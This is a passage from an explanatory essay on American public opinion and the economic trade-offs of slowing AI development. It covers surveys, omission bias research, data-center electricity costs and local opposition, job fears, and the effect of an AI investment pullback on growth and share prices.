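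The 21% is surprising because the public also expects AI to do a lot. Some of the same researchers fed the median answers from the August survey into a model of the economy, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which the economy in 2030 is 8.3% larger than it would be without AI and grows by 5.4% a year. So a typical American's beliefs about AI imply a boom, yet few Americans in the Stanford report expect AI to be good for the economy. The figures come from different surveys, which may explain some of the gap. People may also not have worked out what their expectations imply, or they may not call a boom good if they expect other people to get the money.

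### Expecting a share

Many Americans do not expect to benefit from AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, found that only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally, while 43% thought it would harm them, as reported in WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*. More than three-quarters of experts expected to benefit. More recent polling, covered in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*, suggests that the public's doubts persist. In that poll, 64% of Americans felt AI would not benefit everybody, while only 8% thought it very likely that it would.

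The 43% who expect harm may not see a slowdown as forgoing any benefit. Even if they consider AI's effects and expect them to be enormous, they could still feel relieved by a delay.

Economists have found reasons to take these doubts seriously. In the most extreme scenario of the model that Qazinform describes, the US economy is 32.4% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same. The extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower, while wages in jobs such as construction and transportation are 33.6% higher because those workers become relatively scarce.

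In that scenario, the school secretary in the hypothetical household would earn less, if the job still existed, and the delivery driver would earn about a third more. The couple would gain overall, so their guess of a quarter share might be too low. But the model assumes that AI doesn't directly affect transportation jobs, and a driver who has seen a self-driving car might doubt that assumption.

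In the model, payments worth about 9% of GDP could keep office and professional workers' incomes at the level they would have had without AI. According to the paper, no previous technological change has come with compensation on that scale. The paper doesn't present this scenario as likely, but the scenario shows that a worker can reasonably believe in a boom and still expect to get little of it.

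A patient can benefit from a cure without owning shares in an AI company, although price and insurance would affect who gets it first. Doubts about sharing in the gains should therefore reduce the weight people give to lost income more than the weight they give to delayed cures.

### Blaming someone for its absence

Someone who believes in a cure and expects to receive it may still judge a death from delaying the cure less harshly than a death caused by AI. This would be an example of *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting.

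Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children. The researchers asked how many deaths from side effects the government should accept and still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who wanted to minimize deaths would accept up to nine. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high. Another 57% accepted between one and eight, and 23% accepted none.

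The students' answers changed when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, with 47% accepting nine deaths. Many students apparently objected to the vaccine because it would kill children who might otherwise have lived, and gave less weight to children who would die because the government had withheld it.

In a second experiment, with 28 students, the researchers also described a vaccine that had no side effects but sometimes failed to work. For their own child, the students accepted an average of about 7 deaths in 10,000 from vaccine failure, compared with about 5.5 in 10,000 from side effects. Both risks are of the child dying, but when the vaccine fails, the disease causes the death.

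A slowdown resembles a vaccine that fails to prevent a disease, because in both cases the disease causes the death. If a patient died while waiting for a drug that AI would have helped discover, most people would probably blame the disease, and they might not even know about the missing drug. If an AI system shut down a hospital and a patient died, they would blame the AI or its maker.

Ritov and Baron, in their own and related work, found several reasons for the bias. Many people said that not acting didn't cause the harm, or that they would feel more responsible if they had acted. Some seemed to treat inaction as the norm, so that harm from it felt like a forgone gain, which people mind less than a loss. The last row of the invented couple's table describes this reaction.

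Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenge the idea that the vaccination studies demonstrate a general preference for inaction. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarize the objections that people may have fixed beliefs about life-and-death decisions, and that asking them to trade off small probabilities may be less accurate than asking whether they would vaccinate. Ritov and Baron themselves wrote that most of their participants showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the answers in their first experiment.

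The bias has held up better in simpler situations. Jamison and colleagues repeated a 1991 experiment about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. Some of their 313 American participants read that the player recommended the dressing, and others read that he said nothing as his opponent ordered it. Participants judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence (*d* of about 0.45). The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy, but they didn't repeat the vaccination experiments.

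*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission bias effect of 0.45, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that unfavorable results had gone unpublished. Omission bias may therefore be a better guide to whom voters would blame after a slowdown than to whether they would support one. The history of drug regulation offers a real-world comparison, since officials may fear blame for approving a harmful drug more than for delaying a useful one.

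Omission bias could also work against a slowdown, because passing a law is an action while letting companies carry on is an omission. A voter who blames the law for delaying a cure might judge it more harshly than a government's failure to prevent a disaster. The direction of the bias depends on what people regard as the normal course of events.

Election results suggest that voters also give politicians little credit for preventing harm. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared presidential election results in US counties with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. This may be because people know when they have received relief but often can't tell that preparation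 kept their homes from flooding.

This was a study of past elections, so it can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment could. Voters may not have known about the spending on preparation. The finding is also awkward for supporters of a slowdown, because if voters overlook a flood that never happened, they may also overlook an AI disaster that never happened. A government that slowed AI might avoid blame for late cures but also get no credit for making AI safer.

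### Whether a delayed cure is a harm

Forgone benefits may carry more weight with a person who is already ill. To someone with a fatal disease, a cure that arrives a year too late doesn't feel like a small reduction in a future gain. Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence argued online about whether a slowdown would count as harming such a person.

One reader who favored faster development wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another objected that the word "harm" puts an unfair burden on supporters of regulation, because people demand a stronger justification for a policy that hurts someone than for one that fails to help. For example, a cancer patient could sue a factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure.

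The supporter of faster development replied that someone who stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would surely harm the patient. A government that forbade companies to develop AI would be using force in the same way, they argued, which is very different from a scientist deciding to retire.

The objector agreed that the surgeon's patient would be harmed but didn't think force was the reason, since a surgeon who chose to walk away mid-operation would also harm the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire would harm the scientist, but it wouldn't give future patients a claim to discoveries the scientist had yet to make. The objector conceded that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, but disputed who or what is responsible for it. On this view, the disease is responsible for the death, and regulation fails to prevent it.

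The supporter thought it didn't matter whether a patient can sue, because the death is bad either way and a government should try to avoid it. By then the two agreed that a slowdown could lead to deaths, and the objector was willing to call those deaths a cost. They still disagreed about whether deaths from a delay should count against a policy as heavily as deaths it causes directly.

Ritov and Baron would side with the supporter on that question. They argue that when a decision-maker knows the consequences of both options, deaths from inaction matter as much as deaths from action. The objector thinks the difference between action and inaction matters morally. Calling people's reaction a "bias" assumes the objector is wrong, and experiments can't settle that.

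Counting all deaths equally wouldn't settle whether to slow AI either. The supporter admitted that the case for speed depended largely on the risk from AI being low.

How patients see a slowdown in AI development may depend on how close a cure seems. If no treatment is in sight, they may see the slowdown as one more reason not to expect one. But patients waiting for a drug in its final trial know its name and roughly when it should arrive, and may have begun to plan around it. A delay would feel to them much more like losing something they had, and they might organize to fight it.

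## Burdens people feel before the benefits arrive

Few people are waiting for a particular drug from AI, but nearly everyone pays an electricity bill. People who blame AI for higher bills may expect a slowdown to save them money. Those who fear losing a job to AI or living next to a noisy data center may also expect a slowdown to help them.

The invented couple from the previous section valued their forgone benefit at $50 a year. Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee put the rise in the average electric bill in 2025 at $110, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame*. If the couple blame AI for the whole rise and think a slowdown would prevent another like it, slowing AI seems to leave them $60 a year better off. If they blame AI for only a fifth of the rise, they would save $22, less than the $50 they would give up. A slowdown that left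 existing data centers running might save them nothing.

People increasingly blame data centers for rising electricity prices. Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) cites Heatmap News polls in which the share who named data-center construction as a reason rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% within a year.

### From a data center to a household's bill

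A data center can raise the bills of people who live far away from it:

1. A company asks a utility for power. The largest data centers use as much as a city.
2. The grid operator has to make sure that there will be enough. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The industry calls these capacity payments.
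3. The utility may have to build new lines and substations.
4. State regulators decide who pays. Unless they charge data centers separately, the utility recovers much of the cost through the rates all its customers pay.

The second step can make a small increase in demand very expensive. Suppose a region buys 100 units of capacity at $10 each, for $1,000. Data centers then need one more unit, and because power plants are scarce, the price rises to $15 for everyone. The other customers now pay $1,500 for the same 100 units, so a 1% increase in demand has raised their costs by 50%.

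Something like this may have happened in Illinois. In some areas, data centers account for about 1% of electricity demand, but FOX Chicago's *Illinois voters back plan to shift data center energy costs, poll finds* (2026) connects them to a 595% increase in certain capacity costs. These costs total about $1.7 billion, and other customers pay most of them. If the state's roughly 5 million households paid the whole amount, each would pay about $340, but the true figure is lower because businesses pay part of it too.

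PJM has partly blamed data centers for a 76% increase in wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026. Household bills rise by less because they also cover local lines and other costs.

Elsewhere, the evidence that data centers raise prices is weaker. Reason cites a comparison of states by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, which found only a slight and statistically insignificant link between data centers and fast price increases. A comparison of 50 states could easily miss a real effect, especially since grids cross state lines. But *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) cites a report from the consulting firm Charles River Associates, which also found that data centers hadn't yet raised prices nationally, although it linked them to higher prices in PJM. Bills can even fall near a data center if it comes with new power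 plants, or if it pays for a large share of lines that the utility had to maintain anyway.

Electricity cost 6.1% more in April 2026 than a year earlier, nearly double the overall rate of inflation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. Old equipment and extreme weather explain some of the increase. Household bills don't show how much of the total comes from data centers, so people have to guess, and many overestimate it. In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 77% of Americans said they worried AI would make electricity more expensive.

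Respondents were less certain when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in February and March how AI would affect household utility costs over the next ten years. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% expected a negative effect, 14% expected a positive one, 22% thought the good and bad would balance out, and 26% weren't sure. People may worry about higher utility costs without being confident that they will come.

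Governments could lower bills without slowing AI. An Illinois bill, the POWER Act, would make data centers pay for their own energy and water. In a poll of 800 likely voters, nearly 70% supported it after hearing a short description but no detailed arguments from opponents. Ohio and New Hampshire let large users buy power from outside the main grid. If such measures worked, people who wanted a slowdown because of their bills would have less reason to want one.

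### What five dollars a month does to support

In January 2026, Politico and the polling company Public First asked 2,093 adults about a new data center within three miles of their home. Plautz and Marshall report that 37% supported it, 28% opposed it and 36% did neither. The pollsters then asked about the same data center if it came with higher energy bills. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the results for increases of $5 and $50.

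| Rise in monthly bill | Rise per year | Support |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | None mentioned | 37% |
| $5 | $60 | 23% |
| $10 | $120 | about 18% |
| $25 | $300 | about 14% |
| $50 | $600 | 12% |

The two middle figures are calculations. Politico's article says that support halved at $10 and that 39% of the original supporters remained at $25.

Support for the project fell 14 points at a cost of $5, and only another 11 points at $50. This looks like scope insensitivity, since people reacted more to the existence of a cost than to its size. But the people who stopped supporting the project at $5 may have been the least committed. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, said such a quick decline shows how fragile support is. The pattern was similar in a 2023 University of Chicago poll, in which a majority would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only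 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40.

The smallest and largest increases in Politico's poll, $60 and $600 a year, are close to the $56 and $560 that a household would lose in the earlier examples of a 90-day delay. An increase of $60 a year was enough to make more than a third of supporters withdraw their support for a data center. Politico didn't ask how people would react to missing out on a $60 gain, so the poll can't show whether they would mind that less.

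Opposition to nearby data centers has also grown when poll questions don't mention bills. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), the share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to half by October.

### Living near a data center

People can see and hear some of the other burdens. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that data centers take up land, that their cooling systems can be noisy, and that a growing number burn gas on site. Water use is more disputed. FOX Chicago says that some data centers can use up to 5 million gallons a day, while Reason says that none uses a dangerous amount of local drinking water. Whether a given amount is dangerous depends on the local supply.

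These local effects may matter more than bills. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans designed by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. Two-thirds expected a local data center to raise electricity prices, but nearly two-thirds also expected it to create long-term jobs. Ansolabehere found that support was tied nearly three times as strongly to beliefs about the community's quality of life as to any other belief, including those about electricity prices. This doesn't prove that concerns about quality of life cause the opposition, because someone who dislikes a project for another reason may also say that it would make the area worse.

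Between January and August 2026, the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

Much of this opposition may come from what people hear about data centers rather than from living near one. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center supported a new one, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away, possibly because city dwellers are more used to such buildings. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites an April Pew poll in which living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views.

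People living near data centers have nevertheless changed how they plan to vote. Among those within about a mile of one, support for Democrats rose from 54% in May to 61% in October, compared with a rise from 53% to 55% nationally, according to the YouGov/Economist survey that Mother Jones reports. Opponents of data centers have also won primaries in both parties. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) cites Chuck Gray, a Wyoming Republican who ran ads promising to "stop data centers", and Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who called for state and federal moratoriums.

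### New York's one-year pause

In early June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, approved it, making New York the first state with such a ban.

Electricity bills were an important part of the argument over data centers. In NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), a customer of the New York utility NYSEG compares a bill of $250.13 in October 2025 with one of $528.57 in July 2026. The months differ in weather as well as rates, and neither bill shows how much data centers added. Will Rivera, the Town of Oneonta's supervisor, called the rates "devastating to our community", and more than 700 residents signed a petition for a local ban.

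Reason, a critic of the moratorium, predicted that it would leave the state with less economic activity and fewer jobs. It said data centers can bring nearby communities thousands of jobs and millions of dollars in revenue. President Trump made the same argument about all communities that refuse data centers, writing that they would end up "backwards and poor" while those that accept would get jobs and far lower taxes, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

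Data centers may bring fewer jobs and less tax revenue than they seem to. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that they create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim. Many of the jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished. States also give data centers large tax breaks. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, cites estimates that these cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. Georgia's loss is about $600 per household, but the state couldn't have collected the full amount because some of the data centers would have gone elsewhere without the tax break.

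New York's pause applies to many possible projects, so no single figure can describe the cost of what it blocked. Suppose, as an invented example, that it delays a $2 billion data center by one year. That is the size of one that the developer DC Blox proposed in Indianapolis. If the project would have paid $20 million a year in local taxes, the delay would cost less than $3 per household in New York State. But if all the money would have gone to one town of 5,000 households, the delay would cost $4,000 per household there, and the town council would be very likely to notice the loss even if the rest of the state did not.

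Trump has suggested making the benefit more visible. In October he urged developers to pay a "dividend" to their communities and wrote that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck".

Texas has also paused new projects under Greg Abbott, a Republican governor who previously supported expansion. More than 530 counties and municipalities restrict or ban data centers, according to Heatmap Pro figures reported by TechRadar. Companies canceled projects worth more than $260 billion between January and mid-October 2026, Mother Jones reports, citing Heatmap. Communities lost much less than that, because a large part of the money would have paid for chips and equipment made elsewhere. Some developers will also build in another town instead.

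### Fear for jobs

Many more people fear that AI will take jobs than have lost one to it. AI is changing how programmers work, but how much it will disrupt the labor market is still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

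People worry less about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. About one worker in seven was very worried.

Even a small risk of losing a job can outweigh a higher electricity bill. If a worker who earns $60,000 a year sees a 2% chance of losing the job to AI next year and would need six months to find another, the expected loss is 2% of $30,000, or $600. That is the same as paying $50 more a month for electricity over the year. A worried household might also save more or put off buying a car, which is a burden even if the worker keeps the job.

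A slowdown would protect some of these jobs for a while, but only those that existing models can't do. People who fear for their jobs still have a more direct reason to want slower AI than people who dislike their electricity bills, because more capable models could replace more workers.

Americans also consider the risk to jobs one of AI's most serious, according to an October survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) lists the risks, and the same article in The Pulse of NH includes the full list of benefits.

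| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a "high risk" | Share who see a "big chance" |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | |
| Humans go extinct | 33% | |
| Everyday tasks become easier | | 34% |
| The US dominates AI technology | | 30% |
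| People become more productive | | 20% |
| AI creates many new jobs | | 13% |

Overall, 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. They were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas covered by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys where more people expected AI to help than to harm, by 57% to 16%. For jobs, 12% expected help and 58% expected harm.

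### Opposing a building and opposing AI

A person can oppose a data center because of its noise and still want AI research to go as fast as possible. Blocking enough data centers would slow AI, since companies need them to train and run models, but if one town refuses a data center, the company may just build it in another.

The Annenberg surveys are the best test of whether opposition to data centers goes with opposition to AI, because the researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer 2026. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%, but neither change was statistically significant. If people had turned against data centers because they were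 turning against AI, their answers about AI should have shifted too.

People who use AI a lot also distinguish between AI's effect on the country and a data center near them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), only 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, nearly the same as the 64% of nonusers.

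Trump's supporters were similarly divided in a CNBC poll of registered voters in October. Nearly 55% of those who identify with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home and 40% would oppose one. CNBC asked only about half of its 1,000 respondents about a nearby data center, so the figures for this group are rough. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52% of all voters wanted a pause until Congress adopts safety rules and 63% opposed a nearby data center.

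Other polls do find some connection. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 52% of people with a favorable view of AI would support a data center in their community and 21% would oppose it. This is compatible with the Annenberg result, since someone can use AI every day without liking it. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a new data center in their own community and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the United States. Most opponents therefore object to more than having one nearby, though they might still be thinking of bills or water rather than AI.

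In September, The New York Times and Siena University asked likely voters for their biggest worry about data centers. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% named water or the environment, 21% named local communities and resources, and only 18% cited distrust or dislike of AI.

Job fears are more closely tied to views of AI itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 American adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. The concern was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI use. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents thought the country needed it to compete and that it could lead to medical breakthroughs, but they wanted it to slow down.

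## Losses people would notice at once

Most Americans who want AI development to slow have never lost money or work to a slowdown. They might feel differently if one shrank their retirement savings or halted construction at the building site that employs them. Such losses could be large, because companies and investors have invested heavily in the expectation that AI will keep improving.

### AI's share of growth

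AI-related investment probably accounted for about half of the roughly 2% growth in US GDP over the past year, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, has put the share at about a third.

Economists usually get figures like these from the government's breakdown of GDP. They add up the categories of investment that they link to AI, such as computers, software and data centers, and compare the total with a year earlier:

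contribution to growth = rise in AI investment ÷ last year's GDP

Suppose AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises from $600 billion to $900 billion. The extra $300 billion is 1% of GDP, or half of 2% growth. A rise of $200 billion would be a third of that growth. AI's share of growth therefore depends on the period and on what economists count as AI, such as whether they include a bank's new software. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for 2025 of 0.4 percentage points, which would be about $120 billion.

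Economic growth would slow even if companies only held their AI spending steady. If AI investment stayed at $900 billion the next year, it would add nothing to growth, and if it fell back to $600 billion, it would subtract a percentage point.

US growth wouldn't necessarily halve without the AI boom, partly because GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. When an American company buys $10 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 million, so US GDP doesn't change, and canceling the order wouldn't reduce it.

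Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, found in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that imports of computers and chips offset much of the surge in computer and software investment. His figures leave out data center construction, but he says including it wouldn't change the overall picture. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* still calls the import share an open question.

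The other problem is that the people and money now going into AI wouldn't all sit idle without it. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Yglesias criticizes people who subtract data-center construction from GDP while holding the rest of the economy fixed. Data centers compete with homebuilders for electricians, power and loans. *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025) reports a warning from Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research that AI investment was helping GDP but could slow other sectors through this kind of competition.

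Lower interest rates would make the switch easier. At the start of December, traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). If AI investment fell, the Fed would have less reason to raise them, and cheaper mortgages would let homebuilders hire some of the electricians.

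This takes time, though, and some businesses can't switch. Vertiv makes cooling and power systems, and its revenue has more than doubled since late 2022 because of data centers. It couldn't easily find other customers for all of that equipment.

Both corrections can shrink AI's contribution a lot. If AI investment adds 1 point to growth but half the money goes to imports, the contribution falls to 0.5 points. If other industries then take up half of the remaining resources within a year, the end of the boom would lower growth by about 0.25 points, or $75 billion. These shares are invented, but Neil Shearing of the consulting firm Capital Economics reached a similar figure of about 0.3 points for a pullback in AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

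That equals the yearly cost of the 90-day delay in the earlier 1-point example, but people would be more likely to notice canceled orders and layoffs.

### What falling share prices do to spending

A slowdown could affect savings even faster than it affects construction. When people's shares lose value, they feel poorer, find it harder to borrow and put more money aside. The *wealth effect* is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own.

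Chinn considers a $3 trillion fall in the value of US shares, his benchmark for what would happen if the market didn't recover by the end of 2026. He assumes that people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose:

$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion

Consumption is nearly 70% of US GDP, or about $21 trillion, so $81 billion is roughly 0.4% of it, or about $610 per household. Consumption grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, so growth would slow to about 2.1%. Chinn concludes that this alone wouldn't make the economy shrink.

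The 2.7 cents comes from *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* by Bigot and Espic (2026), two economists at France's central bank. They used US data from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how consumption responds to income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and wealth. They attribute about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth, which would be about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth.

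France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), estimates that wealth effects added only 0.1 points in 2025. Part of the gap may arise because INSEE was studying the effects of AI, while Bigot and Espic counted gains from all kinds of household wealth. If INSEE's estimate is more accurate, $81 billion is too high.

The fall in spending is much smaller than the loss people would see in their accounts. Say the invented couple from the earlier sections have $60,000 in a retirement account, all of it in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A 10% fall in the index would take $6,000 off their balance but reduce their spending by only about $160 a year. They would probably complain about the $6,000. They might get it back if they waited, but it is 120 times the $50 a year they thought AI's future benefits were worth.

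The couple could lose this money without choosing to invest in AI. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026, the S&P 500 rose 93%, and NDTV reports that nearly three-quarters of the gain came from 20 companies, most of them tied to AI. Anyone with an ordinary index fund is heavily invested in these companies.

### Who owns the shares

Shares make up nearly 40% of household wealth in the United States, compared with 15% in France, according to Bigot and Espic. Americans therefore have more to lose from a fall in share prices, but some have far more to lose than others. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 58% of families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. About a third of families in the bottom half by income owned shares, compared with about 95% of those in the top tenth.

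The amounts are even more unequal. The wealthiest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. If US households bore all of a $3 trillion fall in share values, the wealthiest tenth would lose an average of about $200,000 each, and other households about $2,500. Households' actual losses would be smaller, because foreigners and institutions own many US shares.

Wealthy people would notice a fall in share prices first, though they could most easily afford the loss. Retirees might suffer more from a smaller loss, because those who have to sell shares to pay the rent can't wait for prices to recover. A 30-year-old who is still saving can buy more shares at the lower price.

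Families without shares would lose nothing at first. Months later, some might lose work as waiters or carpenters because wealthier people were eating out less or postponing new kitchens. By then they would find it harder to connect the loss to AI.

### Slower growth or a recession

Forecasters disagree about how much damage the end of the AI boom would do. In November, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics argued that the United States would probably avoid a recession as long as demand for AI services stayed firm. Data centers take years to build, so developers would have reason to finish the ones they had started even if they planned fewer new ones. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut.

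His colleague Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more than the United States, because they make much of the equipment. So some of the people hit hardest by an American slowdown would be factory workers in those countries, who can't vote in American elections.

The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman is much more pessimistic. He writes that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". He thinks it would probably be worse than the one after the technology boom of the 1990s, and that unemployment would stay high for several years even if the recession were short. Oxford Economics gave a milder warning. Its modeling suggested that the United States would be "flirting with recession" if technology investment slowed (Pringle, 2025, *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows*).

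The forecasters disagree partly because they imagine different events, so both could be right. Brown assumes that customers keep paying for AI, while Krugman asks what would happen if AI turned out to be a bubble and burst.

The wealth effect alone probably couldn't cause a recession. Falling share prices would have to reduce spending by about $525 billion to stop consumption from growing. If people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, share values would have to fall by more than $19 trillion, well over half of the nearly $33 trillion that the S&P 500 had gained since late 2022. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, warned in August that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending doesn't pay off. But a recession would more likely come from several problems at once.

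Falling share prices could also reduce investment. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that AI investment and the spending encouraged by rising shares together add more than a percentage point to growth, and it expects both to disappear if investors stop believing in future profits. Companies would still owe what they had already promised to pay. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have committed almost $2.4 trillion to things like leases and energy, mostly for AI, and they increasingly borrow to pay for their plans. If they or their suppliers couldn't repay their loans, lenders might lend less to everyone else.

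The 2001 recession doesn't clearly show whether an AI bust would do more or less damage than the dot-com bust. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts* notes that the recession was relatively mild, partly because companies had borrowed less than they have in the AI boom. Today's debts are therefore a reason to worry. But Shearing points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the 1990s, so they had more to lose when orders stopped.

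A recession could also lead companies to automate more jobs. Planet Money cites research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs that earlier technology could automate. Between 1990 and 2017, 88% of the decline in these jobs' share of employment happened during recessions or in the months just before or after them. Companies under pressure to cut costs seem to replace workers they would otherwise have kept.

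If a slowdown caused a recession, companies could replace workers with the AI models they already had. Some people who supported the slowdown to protect their jobs would then lose them sooner. It's uncertain whether this would happen, since companies short of money may also spend less on AI, and some will find AI more useful for helping workers than for replacing them.

### How a slowdown differs from a bust

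In a bust, investors decide customers will never pay enough for AI to justify what companies have spent, so they stop lending, share prices fall, and data centers may stand half empty. In a slowdown caused by policy, customers may want AI as much as ever, but the law prevents companies from training better models for a while.

Companies that own data centers might even benefit from a slowdown at first. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* by Roytburg (2026) that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding capacity and keep earning money from what they had already built. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Chip sellers would do worse, because they depend on customers continuing to build.

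If AI development slowed, companies would need people to keep buying existing models at good prices. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, asked who would pay for the infrastructure, since companies would still have their leases, debts and power commitments. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank said investors have priced AI and chip shares on the assumption of a "relentless pace of technological progress". Both comments appear in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). If they are right, a long slowdown could turn into a bust, because companies would fail to earn the profits that investors had already paid for.

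The policy's design would therefore matter a lot. A company that had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research would have little reason to cancel a data center that takes years to build. A pause of unknown length might lead it to cancel several. A ban on new data centers would stop construction directly, even if it barely slowed research. Lawmakers could also end a slowdown that did too much damage, but they could not restore investors' confidence by law.

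Investors first reacted to Amodei's call for a slowdown on Monday, September 14, two days after he made it. An index of chipmakers closed down 5.9% while an index of software companies rose 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Roytburg reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up between 1% and 2% that morning, although Reuters had recorded a fall for Meta in early trading. This mostly fits Luria's prediction that chipmakers would suffer and their customers would not.

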